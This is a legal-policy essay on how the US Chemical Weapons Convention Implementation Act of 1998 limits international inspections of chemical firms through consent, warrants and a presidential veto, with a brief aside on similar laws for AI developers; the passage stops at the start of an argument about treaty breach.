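# National laws that limit international chemical weapons inspections of firms, and what similar laws for AI firms might contain

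## What the Chemical Weapons Convention asks of firms, and why it needs national law

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors into private chemical plants to check that nobody is making them. Governments began signing it in January 1993, and it came into force on 29 April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries it out, and the inspectors work for the OPCW's Technical Secretariat. Because the treaty binds states rather than firms, the inspectors have no power of their own to enter a factory. Each state has to admit them to its firms under a domestic statute, known as an implementing law, and can write that statute in ways that make their work easier or harder.

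The U.S. *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (US Act) strongly protects firms. If a firm withholds consent to an inspection, the government needs a warrant. Chemical samples may not leave the country for analysis, and the President may refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

An agreement to inspect AI development would raise the same problem. AI developers also hold secrets that a rival would pay for, and national law would have to specify what inspectors may see.

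### The ban and the three schedules

*Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996), in which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended ratification, sets out the main duties. Member states may not develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, even in retaliation, and may not help anyone else to do so. The definition of a chemical weapon is deliberately broad and covers all toxic chemicals and their precursors (ingredients that react to form them), unless someone holds them for a permitted purpose such as industry or medicine, in types and quantities that fit that purpose.

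That last test causes much of the trouble for firms. The same chemical can be lawful in a dye works and count as a weapon somewhere else. To tell the difference, an inspector has to ask how much the plant makes, what materials it uses and where the product ends up, which is information that competitors would also like to have.

The Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by risk. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons, such as sarin and mustard gas, and high-risk precursors that have no significant civilian use. Few Schedule 1 chemicals have civilian uses, but doctors have used one, the nitrogen mustard HN2, as a cancer drug.

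Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry also makes for peaceful purposes, typically in small quantities. One example is thiodiglycol, a solvent for inks and dyes that can also be used to make mustard gas. A Belgian subsidiary of Phillips Petroleum delivered some to Iraq in the 1980s, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Rebarber, 1994), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington.

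Schedule 3 lists chemicals that industry usually makes in large commercial quantities. One is phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now a raw material for polyurethane foam and polycarbonate plastic.

The ban covers even a new poison that appears on none of the schedules, because the schedules do not define what a chemical weapon is. Firms must also report some chemicals that are not on the schedules. These belong to a group called "unscheduled discrete organic chemicals", which includes nearly every other carbon compound. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a November 2003 briefing for Congress, a plant that makes more than 30 metric tons of such a chemical has to register if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. This rule covers many plants that have never had anything to do with weapons.

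### Declarations and inspections

A firm that handles these chemicals above set quantities reports them to its own government. The government passes the figures to the OPCW in a declaration, which covers the state's relevant chemicals, plants and quantities. For scheduled chemicals, the firm reports every year what it expects to produce and, later, what it did produce.

Inspectors may then carry out a routine inspection of a declared site to check the declaration, even if nobody suspects the firm of anything. How closely they look depends on which schedule the site's chemicals are on. At a Schedule 1 site they check that nobody is diverting the chemicals or making undeclared ones, while at a Schedule 3 site they mainly check that the plant's activities match the declaration.

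Any member state may request a challenge inspection, at short notice, of any site in another member state, declared or not. The treaty encourages the two governments to try to resolve any doubt about compliance between themselves first. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, can cancel the inspection only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. Even a firm with no scheduled chemicals could in principle be inspected this way.

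### Why a treaty needs a statute

Article VII of the Convention obliges every member state to pass implementing legislation. The Convention forbids the United States to make nerve gas, but without a statute, prosecutors could not charge a private chemist who made some. The statute also has to make firms report the information the government needs for its declarations, and provide legal authority to enter private premises. Article VII also requires each state to name a national authority, the office that deals with the OPCW on its behalf. In the United States this is the State Department.

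A legislature that dislikes part of a treaty would normally attach a reservation, a statement on joining that the state will not apply some provision or will apply it differently. Reservations can greatly weaken a treaty. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war, but the United States and many other states reserved the right to retaliate in kind, which reduced the Protocol to a ban on first use. Krepon, Smithson and Parachini (1997), in *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, report that the negotiators of the new treaty wanted to stop states from using reservations to block challenge inspections. Article XXII therefore forbids reservations to the articles of the Convention and allows reservations to its annexes only where they are compatible with the Convention's object and purpose.

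This left the US Senate with two options other than rejecting the treaty. It could attach conditions to its consent that bind the President, and it could write exceptions into the implementing law. Both are effective in US law, but neither changes what the United States owes the other members. If a US statute keeps out an inspector whom the treaty lets in, the United States is in breach and has no reservation to excuse it. The Congressional Research Service records that critics of the US Act made this argument about the President's power to refuse inspections. They added that the clause did harm even if no President used it, because other states could cite it when writing their own exemptions.

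### Secrets the treaty already protects

The Convention itself protects trade secrets, and some provisions of national laws only repeat those protections. Article VI requires the Technical Secretariat to avoid undue intrusion into a state's chemical activities. The Confidentiality Annex forbids the OPCW, its inspectors and any observers from revealing what they learn on a visit unless it is relevant to a violation. It also provides for a commission to consider breaches of confidentiality. The OPCW may request only the minimum information it needs to do its job efficiently and on time, a rule the U.S. Congress copied into section 401 of its statute.

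The host state may also protect secrets during a challenge inspection. American negotiators first wanted inspections anywhere and at any time, then settled for a British proposal called managed access. According to Rebarber, it allows the host to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, restrict the kinds of analysis and limit which inspectors enter an area, as long as the host is not doing so to evade the treaty.

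Most of these are rights and duties of states and the OPCW, so a firm worried about exposing a confidential process has to rely on its government to invoke them. Much of what the US Act adds is protection that firms can invoke themselves, such as the right to refuse inspectors entry or to sue for a loss.

### Who wanted exceptions

The chemical industry was not the main source of the demand. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which spoke for the large producers, supported ratification, and Fred Webber testified for the treaty on its behalf in April 1997. According to Krepon and colleagues, he was the only member of his panel who represented companies that would routinely have to declare data and receive inspectors. Industry had also helped the government design and test the reporting forms. When Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, gave colleagues a thick stack of paper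 as a sample of the reporting burden, industry representatives took the real forms around the Senate to show that they were short.

The treaty's trade rules gave these firms a commercial reason to want the United States to join. Members may not sell Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members, and since April 2000 the ban has also covered Schedule 2 chemicals. If the United States had stayed out, American producers would have lost customers in most of the world.

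The National Federation of Independent Business, a small-business group with over 600,000 members, was less sure at first. In September 1996 it wrote a letter expressing "serious concern" about new regulation. Opponents quoted the letter widely. The federation later denied that it had ever opposed the treaty and said it no longer expected the treaty to affect its members.

The Heritage Foundation paper makes the opponents' case most clearly. In it, Rebarber argued that the OPCW would gain "unimpeded access" to American plants that were under no suspicion, possibly including farm businesses that use certain fertilisers or pesticides, and that handling the visits would cost chemical companies a lot of money. Rebarber also argued that these intrusive inspections would still miss a government determined to cheat, and proposed a new treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with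 the United States among the permitted weapons states and exempt from intrusive inspection. Rebarber called the convention's ban on reservations a "direct assault on the prerogatives of the Senate".

"Unimpeded" is too strong, at least for challenge inspections, because the same paper describes managed access. The complaint about cost without benefit is harder to dismiss. Whether it is right depends on how well the inspections work, which nobody could know in 1994.

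Helms, a Republican from North Carolina, chaired the Foreign Relations Committee from 1995 and could keep the treaty from a vote. In January 1997 he listed five concerns. Three were about other countries: whether Russia and others would really disarm, whether anyone could verify it, and how the United States would respond to cheating. The other two were about inspections at home: whether the US Constitution would take precedence over the treaty, and whether confidential business data would be protected. Opponents argued that inspections would violate the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and the Fifth, which protects people from self-incrimination. Krepon and colleagues thought these fears misleading, but two of them had spent months working for ratification, and they wrote about Helms as adversaries. The worry about searches was reasonable, since the treaty sends officials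 into private buildings, and the Clinton administration eventually addressed it by promising warrants.

### From the Senate vote to the US Act

President Clinton had sent the treaty to the Senate in November 1993. The Senate nearly voted on it in September 1996, during the presidential campaign, but the White House doubted that it had the necessary two-thirds majority and withdrew the treaty. On 31 October, Hungary became the sixty-fifth state to ratify, which meant that the Convention would take effect six months later with or without the United States.

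The deadline helped both sides, because it made delay look irresponsible and made the White House willing to make concessions to get a vote. In January 1997 Clinton's staff proposed 12 conditions. In March Helms answered with a list of 21 that he called essential, some of which would have killed the treaty. After some sixty hours of talks, the two sides had agreed on 23 conditions by mid-April and on 28 by 17 April. Warrants were among the last points they settled. Clinton announced that agreement on the day the Senate set a date for the vote, in a statement reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997). Five more conditions went to the floor without agreement, and the Senate struck out all of them. On 24 April it consented to ratification by 74 votes to 26, with Republicans voting 29 to 26 for it.

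Three of the conditions that the U.S. Senate (1997) imposed directly shaped the later statute. Condition 16 deals with OPCW staff who leak American business information, and condition 18 bars the transfer of samples to laboratories abroad. Under condition 28, if the owner does not consent to a routine inspection, inspectors need an administrative warrant, which a court can issue without suspicion of a crime if the site was reasonably selected. A challenge inspection without consent needs a criminal warrant, which a judge issues only on probable cause to believe that somebody has broken the law. The Senate also objected to Article XXII, which bans reservations to the Convention. In condition 1, it required the President to inform every other member that it reserved the right to attach reservations anyway, and in condition 17, it told American negotiators not to accept such a ban again.

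Helms was not responsible for all of this. According to Krepon and colleagues, the ban on exporting samples owed more to a concession that Clinton's National Security Council staff volunteered than to any Republican demand. Senator Joseph Biden, who negotiated for the Democrats, presented the package to colleagues as having "augmented existing protections for industry".

The president's power to refuse an inspection came from the statute, not from the conditions. The administration had sent Congress a bill, but the Senate Judiciary Committee replaced it with S. 610. The Senate passed S. 610 unanimously on 23 May 1997, although some of the treaty's supporters disliked parts of it and hoped to change them later, perhaps when the House and Senate met to reconcile their versions. In October 1998 the House put the text of S. 610, unamended, into a huge appropriations act for the coming year, which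 Clinton signed. The most disputed clauses in the US Act therefore became law without the changes those supporters had wanted.

Even then, American firms had nothing to comply with until the executive branch wrote the detailed rules. Clinton named the State Department as national authority by executive order on 25 June 1999, and the Commerce Department issued its regulations for industry that December, two years and eight months after the Senate's vote. As a result, the US declaration of its chemical industry was late.

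The table lists the protective clauses that the U.S. Congress enacted, with the condition of 1997, if any, that covers the same ground.

| Section of the US Act | What it does | Senate condition |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | Stops the government from making contracts or benefits depend on a waiver of constitutional rights | None |
| 103 | Lets firms claim against the United States for losses that inspectors cause, and provides for sanctions over leaks | 16, in part |
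| 302 | Governs facility agreements, the site-by-site rules for inspections, and gives firms a part in preparing them | None |
| 303 | Requires the national authority to authorise each inspection, and an FBI agent to accompany each team | None |
| 304 | Requires written notice, excludes several kinds of data unless the Convention requires them, and keeps samples in the country | 18, on samples |
| 305 | Requires the government to seek consent, and a warrant where the firm refuses | 28 |
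| 307 | Lets the President deny an inspection that may threaten national security | None |
| 402 | Exempts mixtures with less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical or 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical from reports and routine inspections | None |
| 403 | Exempts unscheduled organic chemicals that arise only as by-products in waste | None |
| 404 | Shields confidential business information from freedom-of-information requests, and makes wrongful disclosure a crime | 16, in part |

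## Routine inspections: consent and administrative warrants

If a firm refuses entry for a routine inspection, the US Act requires a warrant, which is fairly easy to get. The judge mostly checks that the OPCW followed the treaty's procedures, normally hears only the government's side, and must issue the warrant promptly if the papers are in order.

### Why an inspector may need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes. The leading case on inspections is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). In September 1975 a federal workplace safety inspector asked to see the employees' work area at Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm; the agency's selection process had picked it. The inspector had no warrant, so Bill Barlow, who ran the firm, refused to let him in. The Court held, by five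 votes to three, that the safety statute could not authorise entry without a warrant or something equivalent. A chemical firm that the OPCW picks at random, without suspecting it of anything, is in much the same position.

The Court also made the warrant easy to get. The government did not have to show any reason to believe that Barlow was breaking the rules, only that it had chosen the firm under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as how employees are spread across industries and how often the agency wants to visit each area. The majority thought that even this weak test protected owners, because it kept officials in the field from deciding for themselves whom to search and when. A judge would confirm that the inspection followed a plan, and the owner would learn how far the search could go.

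Justice Stevens, writing for the dissenters, objected that the Constitution requires probable cause for a warrant, which a routine inspection by definition lacks. He would have dropped the warrant requirement and considered only whether the inspection programme was reasonable. His objection applies to the US Act too, because a warrant that needs no suspicion gives an innocent firm little ground for keeping inspectors out. The warrant still provides an outside check on how the inspectors chose the firm and a written limit on what they may look at.

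Firms in some industries can be inspected without a warrant. Before *Barlow's*, the U.S. Supreme Court had allowed such inspections for liquor (*Colonnade*, 1970) and firearms (*Biswell*, 1972), reasoning that anyone who enters a trade with a long history of close government supervision has accepted that supervision. In *Barlow's*, the government argued that this reasoning covered every business engaged in interstate commerce, and the Court disagreed. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Court allowed warrantless safety inspections of stone quarries, although quarries had no long tradition of regulation. It based its decision on how pervasive and regular the regulation was.

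### Whether chemical plants are closely regulated

Congress could have let the OPCW inspect chemical plants without warrants if the plants fell into the same legal category as gun shops and quarries. The *Barlow's* majority tried to limit its warrant requirement to workplace safety inspections, but the Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA* (1978) pointed out that the same reasoning seemed to apply to other inspection statutes, including environmental ones.

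In 1996 a government arms control lawyer, writing as "John Adams" in a newsletter of the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group, considered whether inspections under the Convention could proceed without a warrant. Adams concluded that the Supreme Court had never treated the chemical industry as closely regulated and appeared to have rejected the idea in *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986). Environmental statutes already gave federal officials a right to enter chemical plants, but they still needed a warrant if the owner refused them entry. Adams also applied the test from *New York v. Burger* (1987), which allows warrantless inspections only if the industry is closely regulated, the government has a substantial interest, and rules limit the time, place and scope of the search as a warrant would. Adams doubted that the Convention could meet this test, mainly because a challenge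 inspection can reach almost any building in the country.

The argument is weaker for routine inspections, which go only to declared sites and follow detailed rules in the Convention's Verification Annex. After *Dewey*, a lawyer could reasonably argue that a plant which must keep records and file reports on its chemicals every year is regulated closely enough to be inspected without a warrant. But one of the usual reasons for skipping a warrant, that delay lets the owner hide evidence, has little force here. Under the Annex, a state gets 120 hours' notice before inspectors reach a Schedule 3 plant, so the government has several days to see a judge. Warrantless inspection would have saved little time, and Adams expected it to produce years of litigation.

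Adams writes that Edward Tanzman, Barry Kellman and John Yoo all concluded that the United States could insist on warrants without rejecting the Convention. They could point to a clause in the Verification Annex that lets a state take account of its constitutional duties on searches and property when it grants access. But the clause is in the part of the annex on challenge inspections, so it helps less with routine ones. Yoo, in *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (1998), also thought it far from clear how the clause would work, since a state may not use it to hide a violation.

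Adams complained that a 1996 draft of the implementing law provided for warrants in challenge inspections but did not make them compulsory. According to Yoo, a 1997 House version had a warrant process for challenge inspections but none for inspections of declared plants. In a 1998 article, Ronald Rotunda asked whether it was proper to let inspectors who would be looking for evidence of a crime carry out intrusive searches with no procedure for seeking a warrant.

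By then condition 28 had settled the point for routine inspections, but the U.S. Senate had not defined what the government would have to prove to get an administrative warrant. Congress did so in section 305 of the US Act.

The owner now gets a judge's review, but this only partly answers Rotunda's concern, because an FBI agent accompanies the inspectors and making a chemical weapon is a federal crime. An inspection that began without suspicion could therefore turn up evidence for a prosecution.

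### The objection to foreign inspectors

Yoo, then a law professor at Berkeley, raised a separate objection under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, and a warrant does not obviously resolve it. The clause requires the President to nominate, and the Senate to confirm, principal federal officers, but Congress may let the President alone, the courts or department heads appoint lesser ones. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law is an officer and must be appointed in one of these ways.

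Yoo argued that OPCW inspectors fit this description. They choose the plant, decide what to examine, review documents and interview staff, and federal law forbids the owner to interfere. Nobody in the US government appoints them or can give them orders or dismiss them. If they abuse their power, American voters have no official to hold responsible. A witness from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told a congressional subcommittee that he agreed with almost all of Yoo's analysis.

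The Justice Department replied that the clause covers only people who already hold a position in the federal government, so it does not apply to OPCW inspectors. Yoo answered that this would make the clause easy to evade. In *Buckley* the Court had struck down the way Congress appointed the Federal Election Commission. On the department's theory, Congress could have avoided that ruling by giving the commission's powers to a private campaign group.

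Another reply is that governors and state police help to enforce federal law even though no President appoints them. Yoo answered that they act under their own states' authority and are accountable to those states' voters.

Adams accepted most of the objection but thought that a compulsory warrant might answer it, because an American magistrate would then have to approve the inspection. Adams added that this would work only if the magistrate had real power to refuse.

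Yoo wrote before the US Act passed, and objected partly because no American official could block an inspection. Under the Act, the national authority must authorise each inspection, a judge must approve it if the owner refuses, and the President can stop it on national security grounds. The inspectors cannot impose fines or force entry. They therefore have much less independent power than Yoo described, though they still choose the plant and run the inspection once inside. The objection is also weakest where the owner consents, because the inspectors then enter with permission.

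The U.S. Congress expected lawsuits. Under section 503, anyone subject to a search under the Act may challenge its constitutionality in court. Until the end of 2000, judges had to put such cases ahead of almost all other civil business, and a full appeals court had to hear any appeal. Congress let this fast track lapse only a year after the Commerce Department had issued its regulations for industry.

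### Section 305, step by step

Once the Technical Secretariat announces a routine inspection, the national authority must send written notice to the plant's owner and to whoever runs it within six hours, or as soon as possible afterwards. The notice must include what the OPCW has supplied about the type of inspection, the reason for choosing the site, the start time and period, and the inspectors' names and titles.

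Next, the government has to seek the owner's consent. If the owner agrees, no warrant is necessary. The owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason", and a facility agreement cannot take this right away, even if the firm helped to negotiate its detailed rules for inspecting the site.

If the owner refuses, the government may apply to a federal judge or magistrate judge for a warrant. Section 305 forbids a routine inspection without consent or a warrant, but it does not require the government to apply for one. If officials chose not to apply, the inspection would not happen, and the United States would have to explain why to the OPCW. A 1999 executive order lets the Secretary of Commerce obtain and carry out certain of these warrants, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title.

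The judge hears only the government's side (*ex parte*), unless the government requests otherwise. The government must submit a sworn statement (an affidavit) covering the eight points below. If it does, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant. The right-hand column compares each point with the Convention.

| What the affidavit must cover | How it compares with the Convention |
|---|---|
| The Convention is in force for the United States | A formality |
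| The site has to report under the US Act and is open to routine inspection | Depends on US reporting rules, which exempt some plants |
| The purpose of the inspection suits the schedule of chemicals involved | Mostly follows the treaty's stated aims |
| The items, documents and areas for search or seizure | Added by US law |
| The site has had no more than one routine inspection that year, and the national total for Schedule 3 and other organic chemical sites will not pass 20 | Follows the treaty's limits |
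| The OPCW chose the site by the proper procedure | Follows the treaty |
| The earliest start and latest finish | Added by US law |
| The inspection will not run longer than the treaty allows, unless the owner or operator agrees | Treaty limit, but the treaty leaves extensions to the state |

The limit for each site looks stricter than it is. Since the plant may already have had one inspection that year, the warrant can authorise its second, and the Verification Annex also allows two a year. (The site limit in the affidavit does not apply to Schedule 1 plants, where the number of visits depends on the risk.)

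The national limit simplifies a treaty formula. The annex caps combined inspections at a state's Schedule 3 and other organic chemical sites at 20 a year, or at three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites if that is lower. The second figure is lower only for states with fewer than 340 such sites. Yoo reports that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had estimated that more than 10,000 American sites would fall into the organic chemicals group alone. If that was even roughly right, the American and treaty limits are both 20 a year.

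The rules on choosing a site also follow the treaty. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants, the affidavit must show that the OPCW picked the site at random, for example by computer, with weightings for a fair geographical spread and for what it knew about the plant. This is the kind of neutral plan that the U.S. Supreme Court wanted in *Barlow's*. But the US government does not select the site itself and has to rely on what the Technical Secretariat tells it. In *Barlow's*, the government's application asserted that the visit was part of an inspection programme, and the Court noted that it neither described the programme nor explained why the firm fell within it. A careful judge might therefore want evidence beyond the OPCW's statement that the choice was random.

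A warrant could narrow an inspection where its requirements go beyond the treaty's. If US law exempts a plant from reporting, the government cannot truthfully swear that the plant has to report, even if the OPCW believes the treaty covers it. The list of items and areas also fixes the scope of the search before inspectors have seen the plant. A longer visit needs the owner's agreement, whereas the treaty lets inspectors agree on an extension with the government.

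The purpose stated in the affidavit could also matter. For a Schedule 3 plant, that purpose has to be checking that activities match the declaration. The Verification Annex adds the specific aim of checking that the plant has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. An owner could argue that a warrant using the Act's wording does not cover that search, but the argument is not strong, because secret production of a nerve agent would plainly not match the declaration.

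The Act's definition of a routine inspection excludes an "initial inspection", the OPCW's first visit to certain sites. The government must still seek consent for an initial inspection and may still apply for a warrant, but the eight-point affidavit requirement does not expressly apply.

### Penalties, and why consent cannot be a condition of a contract

Section 306 makes it unlawful to wilfully refuse entry to an inspection that the Act authorises, or to disrupt or delay one. The sensible reading is that an inspection is not authorised until the owner has consented or a judge has issued a warrant. On that reading, a refusal before then is lawful, which is consistent with the owner's right to refuse for no reason. In *Barlow's* the Court read the workplace safety rules in a similar way, so that an owner who insisted on a court order had committed no crime.

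Under the Act as Congress passed it, a firm that refuses an inspection after the warrant arrives faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation, and each further day counts as a new violation. The firm can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who considers its record and ability to pay, and it can appeal to a federal court. Anyone who knowingly breaks the rule also risks a criminal fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The government can also ask a district court to order the firm to comply, which may work faster than fines. $25,000 a day is not much money for a large chemical company, so the threat of prison and the court order probably matter more.

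Under section 102, the government may not make anyone give up a constitutional right, for any purpose connected with the Act or the Convention, in return for a contract or any other benefit. Many firms that handle dangerous chemicals also sell to the government, so without this ban their contracts could have required them to admit the OPCW. Section 308 adds the same ban to federal procurement law, but exempts inspections that check whether a contractor is doing the work it agreed to do. A defence contractor therefore has the same right to demand a warrant as any other firm.

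### A refusal at a Schedule 3 plant

Suppose the OPCW chooses to inspect a plant that makes phosgene, and the owner objects. The treaty and the Act fix some of the times below. The others are guesses, because the Act sets no deadline for the owner's answer or the judge's decision.

- Hour 0: The Technical Secretariat notifies the State Department that a team will reach the plant in 120 hours.
- Hour 6: Written notice reaches the owner and the plant manager, and the government asks for consent.
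- Hour 30: The owner refuses and gives no reason. This is lawful.
- Hour 54: Officials finish the affidavit. It states that the plant has to report its phosgene, that it has had no other inspection this year, that this would be the country's twelfth inspection of the kind, and that the OPCW chose the plant by a weighted random draw.
- Hour 60: A magistrate judge reads the affidavit without hearing from the owner and signs the warrant.
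- Hour 120: The inspectors arrive with an FBI agent and the warrant. If the owner still keeps the gate shut, the penalties begin.
- Hour 144: The 24 hours that the treaty allows for a Schedule 3 inspection run out, and the team leaves unless the owner agrees to a longer visit.

In this version the refusal doesn't delay the inspectors. An owner who wanted to delay them would do better to consent at first and change his mind when the team arrived. The government would then have to find a judge while the inspectors waited outside. They would still have their full 24 hours, because the treaty counts from the moment they get access, but the plant would gain about a day to move things. The extra day would rarely make much difference, since the owner has already had almost five days. It would matter more at a Schedule 2 plant, where the treaty requires only 48 hours' notice.

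It is unclear whether the government has ever applied for one of these warrants. Section 309 requires the President to report to Congress every year on inspections in the United States, including their number, their cost and any suspected industrial espionage, but it does not specifically require reporting on refusals or warrants. In *Barlow's* the Court expected most businesses to let inspectors in without a warrant, and the government had not shown a widespread pattern of refusals. Chemical firms have even less reason to refuse, because the judge must issue the warrant if the affidavit is complete, and refusing would probably gain them a short delay at most.

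## Challenge inspections: probable cause and the President's power to refuse

A challenge inspection can go to undeclared places, such as a warehouse, an army base or a private house. This matters because a government that makes chemical weapons in secret is unlikely to do so at a site it has declared. The US Act requires a criminal warrant if a private owner refuses entry, and it lets the President refuse the inspection altogether.

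### The treaty procedure

The United States first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, with no right of refusal, in a draft treaty that Vice-President George Bush presented in Geneva in 1984. According to Smithson's *Still Rudderless* (1999), the demand shocked other governments because states had until then checked arms control agreements only with satellites and spies. Article IX of the final treaty kept much of the idea (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site).

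Article IX sets deadlines for the talks that should normally come before a challenge inspection. A state asked for an explanation has ten days to answer. If doubts remain 60 days after a request made through the Executive Council, the state that raised them can ask for a special session of all member states. By 2001 China, Cuba, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia were arguing that a state had to exhaust these steps before it could request an inspection. The chemical weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker disagreed in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Has It Enhanced U.S. Security?* (2001), and the text supports him, because it recommends consultation "without prejudice" to the right to request an inspection.

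The request goes to the Executive Council and to the Director-General, who heads the Technical Secretariat. It must describe the suspected violation, identify the treaty provisions involved and include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. The exact location can follow, as long as the Director-General can pass it to the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.

The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. Stopping it takes the votes of three quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, so abstaining or missing the meeting has the same effect as voting to let the inspection go ahead. The accuser and the accused cannot take part. If both sit on the Council, the inspection can't be stopped when at least nine of the other 39 members don't vote against it.

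Part X of the Verification Annex, titled *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the same site, sets the deadlines. The host state must bring the team to the site's perimeter within 36 hours of its arrival in the country and let it inside within 108 hours of that arrival. The time in between is largely for negotiating the perimeter. If the host objects to the one the accusing state drew, it may propose another, which must enclose all of the first. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the host's perimeter is used.

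Meanwhile, the inspectors can log and photograph vehicles leaving the site, and inspect them under managed access. Personal cars are exempt, which is an obvious gap. The inspectors can also take air, soil and effluent samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. Once inside, they have 84 hours unless the host agrees to more.

The deadlines are much tighter for a plant that its government has already declared for scheduled chemicals. The inspection team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and enters after a briefing of no more than three hours.

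### The constitutional clause

Paragraph 41 of Part X lets a host state take account of its constitutional duties, but still obliges it to give "the greatest degree of access" consistent with them. The same paragraph lets the state, under managed access, take the measures necessary to protect national security. The state may not use either provision to conceal a violation. If it gives less than full access, paragraph 42 requires it to make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in some other way.

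The clause is in an annex, but the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* treats the annexes as being as binding as the articles. If an American judge refused a warrant, the State Department could therefore defend itself by citing both the text of the treaty and the US Constitution.

Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, thought this defence would fail. If Iran kept inspectors out of a factory to protect the owner's rights, they argued, the United States would assume that Iran was hiding something, and other governments would assume the same of the United States if it refused entry. They also doubted that any alternative could satisfy the accuser, because a host that denies entry can offer only its word. But the accuser would have more than the host's word. Inspectors at the fence would still have their samples and traffic logs, and the owner might agree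 to open part of the site, though none of this would reveal what was in a locked building.

### A criminal warrant on another state's suspicion

Under section 305(b)(4) of the US Act, the government must show probable cause on oath to get a criminal warrant, and must describe "with particularity" the place it wants to search and the things it wants to seize. It gives the judge the evidence or reasons that the requesting state supplied, a list of the areas, records and samples involved, and any other evidence of a violation of the Act. Congress ordered judges to issue warrants for routine inspections promptly, but did not do so for criminal warrants.

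In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court told judges to decide probable cause by weighing all the circumstances, including how reliable an informant is and how the informant got the information. The Court found probable cause in that case even though the informant was an anonymous letter-writer who accused a couple of drug dealing, but the police had checked parts of the letter before they applied for the warrant.

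Hersey and Ventura expected that a foreign government's request would not establish probable cause. The treaty doesn't require the requesting state to reveal its source, which will often be a spy or another secret intelligence source. Without that information, a judge could not tell whether the source was reliable or how it got its information. The requesting state also has to identify only the site, while a criminal warrant must specify both the place to be searched and what the searchers are looking for.

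They were writing about an April 1997 bill. The US Act is somewhat more helpful because it lets the government add its own evidence. For example, the FBI could watch the site or interview former employees. The treaty also requires more than a bare allegation, though in practice the requesting state will decide how much of its information is "appropriate" to share.

A harder problem is that American officials would themselves have to swear to the suspicion to get a warrant. If they already had probable cause to believe that a firm was making nerve agent, they would be unlikely to wait for another country to complain. If they did not, and the requesting state would not share its intelligence, they could not honestly swear to it. A warrant is therefore least likely when a challenge inspection would be most useful, which is when a foreign government knows something that the host government does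 not know or claims not to know.

The notice rule further discourages foreign intelligence services from sharing evidence. Under section 304, the written notice to the owner must include "all appropriate evidence or reasons" that the requesting state provided. The warrant hearing normally takes place without the owner, but the notice goes to the firm under suspicion. Officials could presumably withhold secret material by deciding that it was not "appropriate", but a foreign intelligence service would have to trust them to do so.

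The requesting state wants to know whether the United States is complying with the Convention, but the judge needs evidence that somebody has violated the US Act, and a breach of the Convention may not violate the Act. Suppose a firm doesn't report a plant because section 402 exempts its mixtures, but another state believes the treaty covers them. That state has a genuine complaint under the treaty, but the firm has broken no US reporting rule, so the complaint alone could not support a warrant.

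None of this applies to an army base, where the government itself is the owner and can consent.

### The warrant and the treaty clock

The table shows a hypothetical case in which a member state suspects that an undeclared private warehouse in the United States holds an ingredient for sarin. The middle column gives the latest times the treaty allows. The timing of the American steps is a guess, because section 305 sets no deadline for the owner's answer or the judge's decision.

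| Hours after notice | Treaty deadline | Possible events in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Director-General sends the request to the State Department | Officials check what US agencies know about the warehouse |
| 12 | The inspectors land, and the Council's time to stop them is over | The owner receives written notice and a request for consent |
| 24 | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave | The owner refuses |
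| 36 | The host accepts the perimeter or proposes another | Prosecutors ask the requesting state how it knows, and it will not name its source |
| 48 | The inspectors reach the perimeter and can start sampling outside it | FBI agents interview former employees and learn little |
| 84 | Talks about the perimeter may continue | A judge reads the affidavit and finds no probable cause |
| 120 | The inspectors must have access to the site | Officials have neither consent nor a warrant, so they cannot lawfully let the inspectors in |
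| 204 | An inspection that began at hour 120 ends, unless the host extends it | The inspectors have seen the warehouse only from outside |

The government in this example lacks evidence, but the judge has enough time. Access is due after 120 hours, the same as the notice period for a routine inspection of a Schedule 3 plant. At a declared plant, the government could run out of time as well, because access would be due at hour 39, leaving prosecutors less than two days to build a criminal case.

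Other countries would also learn of the refusal, because the inspectors' final report has to assess how much access and cooperation they received, and the Director-General sends it to every member state. The Executive Council then considers whether a violation has occurred. It could accept the constitutional explanation, but it would have no findings from inside the warehouse.

### What section 307 allows

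One sentence of the U.S. Code lets the President, "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests.

Section 307 applies to both government and private sites, and to both routine and challenge inspections. The threat doesn't have to be likely. The President doesn't have to consider whether covering some equipment would be enough, give reasons, or offer the inspectors an alternative.

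### Whether a refusal would breach the treaty

The argument that it would has five steps.

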